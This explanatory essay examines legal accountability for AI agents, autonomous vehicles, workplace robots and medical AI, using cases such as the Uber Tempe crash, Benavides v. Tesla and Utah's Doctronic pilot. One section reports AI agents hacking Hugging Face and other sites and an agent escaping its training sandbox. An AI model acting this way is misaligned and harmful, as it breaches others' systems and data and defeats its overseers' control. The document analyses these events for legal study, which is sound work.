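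| Use | The instructions | Did Alice ask for anything dangerous or try to get round a safeguard? |
| Ongoing care | Monitoring and repairs | Had the companies seen similar behaviour before and left it alone? |

For each layer, Hilbert would have a court identify who made the decision, determine whether that decision caused foreseeable harm, and divide the responsibility. The method doesn't produce exact percentages, and being in the chain doesn't make a person liable. A court also doesn't have to decide whether a machine can think.

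This checklist is useful because it includes decisions made long before the accident. A claimant who looked only at the night of the booking would find that Alice was asleep and the agent acted alone. By working through the five layers, the claimant would also find the people who decided how much freedom the agent should have.

But the method doesn't make foreseeability any easier to judge. Hilbert says that every AI system results from "a chain of deliberate human choices". The same is true of bridges, and it doesn't mean that any of the choices was careless. If the developer and the company that sold the agent had both tested it well, a court could go through all five layers and still find nobody at fault.

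Hilbert recognises four further obstacles and suggests remedies for some of them. When several companies contribute to a harm, it may be impossible to separate their shares. He compares this with American law on hazardous waste, under which one company can sometimes face the whole clean-up bill. Pooled insurance or a fund like the American one for vaccine injuries could also pay victims when the cause is uncertain. Because evidence may be secret, he proposes that when a foreseeable harm occurs, the company should have to show that it had taken adequate care. Systems also change after their release, so people who later remove safeguards should answer for doing so. Lawsuits can take years while a system continues to run, so he wants governments to have more technical staff and closer links between testing and enforcement.

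In *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, the lawyer Matthias Artzt and the AI researcher John deVadoss argue that legal duties should follow mainly from an organisation's decision to let an agent act without human review. They also say that oversight counts only if the person responsible has the information, authority and time to stop a harmful action. Their rule is simpler to apply than five layers, and it suits businesses, which can restrict an agent before they switch it on. It is less suitable for consumers. Alice also let an agent act without reviewing each step, but she could restrict it only by asking, and it did not comply.

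### After the intrusions of 2026

Alice's case is invented, but lawyers now have real ones. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Five days later, OpenAI reported that its own agents were responsible, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). METR then investigated and found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had carried out the attack. In its own account on 26 August, OpenAI said several models had been involved, mainly an internal research model with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets and no other customer content.

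California alleges that OpenAI's models also obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, and Dickinson Wright says one of the sites contained health information. OpenAI says it has notified "dozens of third parties" about its agents' activities. According to California's complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but told investigators there had been more than 80. Not all of these were successful attacks. The figures show how much outsiders depend on OpenAI for information, since the people who could sue may not know that an agent was ever in their systems.

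Two state governments and a nonprofit have sued OpenAI.

| Who sued | When | Main legal basis | What they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit | 29 September 2026 | California's laws on hacking and unfair competition | An order to stop OpenAI's technology from entering other people's systems without permission |
| Florida's attorney general | By 9 November 2026 | Consumer protection | Limits on how OpenAI develops and advertises its products |
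| California's attorney general | 16 November 2026 | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Court orders, civil penalties and any profits from misconduct |

Florida also sued OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. Hugging Face, the company that the agents hacked, is not among the claimants. It indicated that it would not sue, and the chip maker Nvidia has since agreed to buy it. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that LASST doesn't claim to be a victim and relies on the unfair competition law for its right to sue. OpenAI calls LASST's suit "completely without merit".

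California's claims were untested in court when the state filed them in mid-November, and LASST's suit was still in dispute the week before. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named OpenAI organisations would owe $400,000 in total. The count could be far higher if it included misleading statements to the public. An order that changed how OpenAI tests its agents might matter more than the penalties. The penalties are meant to punish and deter, and they wouldn't compensate anyone whose data the agents had taken.

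OpenAI's liability may depend largely on what it knew before July. LASST argues that the company knew its agents were running without proper safeguards (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). The earlier intrusion in Australia could support this, but only if OpenAI had learned of it before July. Outside researchers did not connect the May attack on RubyGems, a software registry, with OpenAI's agents until later. The order of events therefore doesn't show what the company knew.

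OpenAI will find it harder to plead ignorance about events after July. California alleges that another agent escaped from its test environment during training on 20 September. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected the escape within minutes, but nothing stopped the training automatically, and training continued for two more hours until human reviewers stepped in. If that is true, the company could recognise the danger but lacked a quick way to stop it.

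Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that "every major AI lab" has found. Anthropic has disclosed that its own models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Evidence that the problem is widespread might help OpenAI show that its precautions were normal for the industry. But it could also help California, because it is hard to argue that a danger was unforeseeable if every major lab had already met it.

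## How is accountability assigned for self-driving cars, robots and medical AI?

Courts have little experience with software agents, but they have dealt with injuries from cars and factory robots for years, and with medical errors for much longer. In some arrangements, a person watches the machine work and has to step in if something goes wrong. In others, a company takes over that role, and nobody on the spot has to intervene. Responsibility for the same accident can therefore fall on different people depending on the arrangement, even if the machines are equally capable.

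### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own self-driving system. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash, early enough to stop. But it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber's engineers hadn't designed it to expect people to cross outside marked crossings.

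The system detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the collision. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, to stop the car from reacting to false alarms, and had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking. The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

Vasquez was looking down while her phone streamed a television programme. The investigators named her distraction as the probable cause. They also criticised Uber, which had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one and rarely checked whether the remaining person was paying attention.

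Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation.

The case resembles a moral crumple zone, in which the nearest human absorbs the blame, but Vasquez could have prevented the death, since a driver watching the road would probably have braked in time. She alone faced charges, possibly because her failure was easy to describe to a jury, whereas Uber's failures came from several decisions by different people who were not in the car.

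### Benavides v. Tesla

A civil jury can divide the fault, as one did after a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which steers the car and controls its speed but requires the driver to stay attentive. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His Model S went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and Dillon Angulo was badly injured.

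McGee admitted he had been careless. His foot had been on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. The claimants argued that Tesla shared the fault because it let drivers use Autopilot on roads the system wasn't designed for and encouraged them to trust it too much. In August 2025 the jury held Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%.

The jury put the victims' losses at about $129 million. Tesla's third came to $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, so Tesla owes about $243 million even though the jury assigned most of the fault to the driver.

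Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber, a business lobby, filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, arguing that the law shouldn't require carmakers to adopt features that aren't standard in the industry. Such a rule would protect companies from juries that invent requirements with hindsight. But it would also make it hard to challenge the first company to sell a risky new system, because no industry standard for it would exist yet.

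Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court based that limit on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, the company would owe about $170 million in total.

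The jury could consider how Tesla had designed and sold the car as well as what McGee did. That makes it harder for a company to rely on warning drivers to stay attentive if it knows that many won't. But McGee was still legally the driver, and the verdict didn't change that for other Autopilot users.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 changes who counts as responsible for the driving. It applies to vehicles that the government has authorised as able to drive themselves safely and legally without a person monitoring them. The government must set safety principles that require these vehicles to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver.

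Suppose an authorised car is driving itself on a motorway and hits the back of a van. The Act and an earlier insurance law divide the responsibilities as follows.

| Party | Who this is | What it answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity | Usually the carmaker or the software developer | How the car drives itself, and whether it stays safe after authorisation |
| User-in-charge | A person in the car who could take the controls | Being fit to drive, taking over when the car asks, and matters such as insurance and children's seat belts |
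| Licensed operator | A company that runs vehicles with no user-in-charge, such as robotaxis | Overseeing journeys and dealing with breakdowns and other problems |
| Insurer | The company that insures the car | Compensating the victims first |

While the car is driving itself, the user-in-charge cannot be prosecuted for offences that arise from the driving, such as speeding or dangerous driving. Regulators can instead fine the self-driving entity, order it to fix the problem or suspend its authorisation. The company also commits a crime if it withholds important safety information from the regulators or gives them false information.

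Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the van driver can claim from the car's insurer without proving that the software was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer.

The weak point is the handover, because the person loses her immunity if she doesn't take over in the time allowed after the car signals her to. United Nations rules for motorway self-driving systems generally give the driver at least ten seconds before the car begins an automatic stop. At 70 mph, a car travels more than 300 metres in that time. Ten seconds may be enough for someone who has been reading, but someone who has fallen asleep may not respond at all. If the period is too short, the law shifts the blame back to a person who had no realistic chance of taking control.

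The 2018 insurance rules have been in force since April 2021, but at first they covered no cars because the government had listed none as self-driving. The main parts of the 2024 Act, including authorisation and the user's immunity, depend on further regulations, which the government planned to complete in the second half of 2027. In 2025 the government said it would bring forward permits for small passenger services to spring 2026.

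### Driverless cars in California

California already has driverless taxis on its roads. A company needs permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test or deploy cars without a driver, and from the Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers. The company must also show that it can pay at least $5 million in damages.

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, watched an empty self-driving Waymo taxi make an illegal U-turn but couldn't write a ticket because there was no driver to receive it. Under a state law that took effect on 1 July 2026, police can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must pass it on to the DMV.

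The notice isn't a fine, but the DMV can restrict or withdraw the permit for a whole fleet, while an ordinary ticket affects only one driver. It suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, after a crash in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. The DMV suspended the permits three weeks later, partly because it said the company had misrepresented the safety of its vehicles.

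Cruise later admitted to filing a false report with federal regulators and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Prosecutors in Tempe had charged the person behind the wheel, but the Cruise car had no one in that seat, so the authorities had to pursue the company.

### Robots at work

Factory robots usually involve at least three parties. The European Union's Machinery Directive sets the duties of those who build the machine, and separate EU workplace safety laws apply to the employer. A new Machinery Regulation will replace the directive on 20 January 2027.

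Suppose a furniture factory wants a robot arm to pass panels to its workers. The arm's maker sells it without a gripper and not for any particular task, and has to supply instructions for installing it safely. An integrator adds the gripper, sensors and controls. The integrator normally counts as the manufacturer of the finished installation, so it has to assess the risks, reduce them and declare that the installation meets EU rules. The employer has to train its staff, maintain the equipment and make sure people use it safely. If the employer assembles the installation itself, it takes on the manufacturer's duties too.

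This division makes sense because the maker of a robot arm can't assess its risks without knowing the task. An arm that is harmless with a soft gripper may be dangerous with a blade. When a robot works beside people without a fence, the integrator has to limit its speed and force, or make it slow down or stop when someone comes close.

A death at a Volkswagen plant in Baunatal, Germany, in June 2015 shows why the duties have to cover more than normal operation. A young contractor was helping to set up a robot inside its safety cage when it grabbed him and crushed him against a metal plate. Volkswagen initially blamed human error rather than a fault in the robot. Prosecutors were considering whether to charge anyone, and if so, whom.

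Attributing an accident to "human error" doesn't establish who neglected a duty. A fence protects people outside it, but somebody has to go inside to install and repair the robot. EU rules require the manufacturer to consider setup, maintenance and foreseeable misuse, and the employer to provide safe procedures. An investigator would therefore need to know who could start the robot while the man was inside, and what was supposed to prevent that.

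The new regulation also requires the manufacturer's risk assessment to cover behaviour that a machine is designed to develop after it goes on sale. An independent body has to assess any safety component whose behaviour keeps changing through machine learning. Anyone who later modifies a machine in a way that creates a new hazard can take on the manufacturer's duties for that change.

### Why doctors remain liable

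Most medical AI only advises doctors, so their position differs from that of a self-driving car's user. Courts in the United States and Germany judge malpractice claims under the usual negligence rules, comparing the doctor's conduct with what a competent doctor would have done in the same circumstances. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* cites a legal analysis finding that courts still hold individual clinicians to this standard, and that relying on an AI recommendation gives them only limited protection.

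The doctor can examine the patient, knows things the software may not, and is free to reject its advice. These are good reasons to expect her to use her judgement, but they are weaker if she has two minutes per scan and cannot see how the system reached its conclusion.

*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) describes a radiologist who suspects a tumour is malignant. An AI system with a better record than his classifies the tumour as benign with high confidence. He defers to the system, and the patient dies of cancer.

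The doctor would have been right to trust his own judgement this time, but doing so over many patients would have led to more mistakes. Lang and colleagues leave the legal question aside and argue that nobody may deserve the blame. They want doctors, hospitals, programmers and their companies each to take on some responsibility voluntarily. A hospital could do so by paying for a second opinion whenever a doctor and the AI disagree about a possible cancer.

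AI can also add to a doctor's duties when the patient is the one using it. Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, discuss a chatbot that reported no problem with taking Paxlovid, a Covid drug, alongside the heart drug verapamil, a dangerous combination. Under a long-standing American doctrine, a drug company can generally meet its duty to warn patients by warning the doctor who prescribes the drug. That doctrine works differently when a chatbot advises the patient directly, because no doctor is involved in the advice. Etkin and Joralemon argue that doctors may have to ask patients whether they have taken advice from a chatbot. A doctor could then be liable for failing to ask about a system that she neither chose nor controls.

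### How jurors judge a doctor who disagrees with AI

Bernstein and colleagues (2025) tested how AI affects jurors' views of a radiologist's mistake. They gave 1,334 American adults a description of a lawsuit in which a radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer, according to AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions. The results for the brain bleed included these:

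| What the mock jurors read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About a third |
| The AI found the bleed | 73% |

The radiologist's defence was weaker when the AI found a bleed that he had missed. If the AI missed it too, that helped him little unless jurors also knew the AI's error rate. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) quotes Bernstein as saying that the size of the effect surprised the team. A low error rate probably helped because it suggested that the bleed was hard to see.

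In the fifth version, the AI found the bleed and jurors learned how often its alarms are false. Learning this also made them less severe, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* Their leniency seems fair. If an AI flags 20 scans and only one shows a real bleed, a radiologist who dismisses all 20 alarms is right 19 times, but a jury will hear only about the missed bleed. Courts should therefore let jurors see the error rate, provided someone measured it on similar patients.

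*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reports a second experiment, which described a patient with ovarian cancer who was harmed after chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

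| AI's advice and the doctor's response | US public | German public | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard dose, accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard dose, rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

The German doctors' views matter because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts, whereas American juries choose between experts hired by each side. All three groups thought worse of a doctor who rejected standard advice, but none showed a clear preference when the advice was non-standard. This counts against the fear that malpractice law will punish doctors for following an AI that recommends non-standard treatment.

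The evidence for the German doctors is weaker than for the public. There were only 248 of them, and the results are compatible with a gap of up to 0.67 points in favour of accepting non-standard advice, almost as large as the gap for standard advice. The study also excluded over 40% of participants because they didn't finish or failed attention checks, though the researchers had set these rules in advance. Nobody in either experiment heard witnesses or discussed the case with other jurors.

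The two studies suggest that AI can change how people judge a doctor, even though the doctor is still the one on trial. A doctor who knows this may follow the AI to protect herself, even when she has good reason to think it is wrong. People's attitudes may also shift. Bernstein told Penn State that perceptions of AI are changing quickly along with the technology.

### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

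Utah is testing an arrangement in which software would take over a doctor's decision. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, allows a company called Doctronic, for 12 months with one possible extension, to renew prescriptions with AI.

A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle. The software checks her prescription against a national database and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in her health. It can then renew the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days, or pass the case to a doctor. It can't start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The roughly 190 drugs it can renew include many familiar ones for allergies and high blood pressure, but also blood thinners and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide,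 where a mistake could be serious.

The agreement reduces human review in three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews every decision afterwards.
- After that, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Other accounts differ. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* says that doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, which would be a much stronger test. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says that only 10% of cases will be checked in the second phase.

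Even if doctors found no dangerous renewals among 250 patients, the true rate could still be about 1 in 80. The later samples would also be slow to catch rare errors. If the software handled 2,000 renewals a month and two were dangerous, a 5% sample would include one of them only about once every ten months. Complaints and reports from pharmacists would therefore matter a lot.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the trial. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) explains that the state refused because doctors were still approving every renewal. That reason addresses the worry about immediate danger, but not the board's concern about what happens once doctors stop approving each renewal.

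Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review these agreed 91% of the time. When that doctor wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved 97% of the recommended renewals. Neither approved the other 3%, about 2% of all requests. Doctors thought the AI was overly cautious in 31% of the cases it referred to them.

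These figures are encouraging, but the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. The test was also generous, because it counted a renewal as appropriate if either of two doctors approved it. The state has started an independent evaluation. Doctronic says it can adjust the software to approve more requests, but the old results would be weaker evidence about the new version. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says that nobody had reported a serious safety incident after about three months, although outside testers had found weaknesses that someone might exploit deliberately.

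The trial was still in its first phase after seven months, so these results show how often doctors agree with the AI, not how safe the AI is on its own. Utah has nevertheless expanded to pilots by three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

The agreement does not stop a patient harmed by a renewal from suing Doctronic. The company is "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the system, and must cover claims against the state agencies involved. But the state has promised not to discipline Doctronic for letting software authorise renewals, as long as the company keeps to the agreement. The same protection covers a doctor whose name appears on a renewal, if that was her only involvement and she had no direct contact with the patient. This is fair to the doctor, who would otherwise risk her licence over decisions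 she never saw, but it also means that no individual's licence is at stake for those decisions.

Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard as a doctor, according to Becker's Hospital Review, which doesn't name the insurer. The policy may make it easier for a patient to collect compensation, but it can't determine who is liable. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor who sits on Utah's advisory group for healthcare AI, says courts haven't settled the question of liability, mostly because no one has asked them to decide it.

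### When responsibility moves with control

| Arrangement | Who controls the outcome | Did legal responsibility move to a company? |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's test car | Software, with an employee supervising | Not in criminal law, though Uber paid a settlement |
| Tesla's Autopilot | Software and the driver | Partly, after a jury divided the fault |
| Authorised car in Britain | Software that nobody has to monitor | Yes, for the driving, once the Act is in force |
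| Driverless taxi in California | Software that a company operates | Yes, mainly through permits and notices |
| Factory robot in the EU | Manufacturer, integrator and employer | It was already divided among them |
| AI that advises a doctor | The doctor, at least formally | Mostly not |
| Doctronic in Utah | A doctor for now, software later | Partly: the company is responsible for the system, but courts haven't settled malpractice claims |

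Responsibility moved most clearly where a legislature or licensing authority decided beforehand that nobody had to supervise the machine. It could then require a company to accept the driver's duties as a condition of using the road. Prosecutors and malpractice courts act after an accident, under rules that already give the driver or doctor a duty, so they have much less freedom to move that duty to someone else. A jury can still assign part of the responsibility to the manufacturer.

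This gives companies a reason to keep a human formally in charge. A carmaker that calls its system "driver assistance" leaves most of the driver's duties with the customer, even if the system does nearly all the driving. The British Act is meant to limit this. It allows the government to restrict terms such as "self-driving" to authorised vehicles, and makes it an offence to market other vehicles in a way that could confuse people about whether they need to pay attention. A company can still avoid the duties of a self-driving entity by not seeking authorisation, but it then has to make clear to customers that they are driving.
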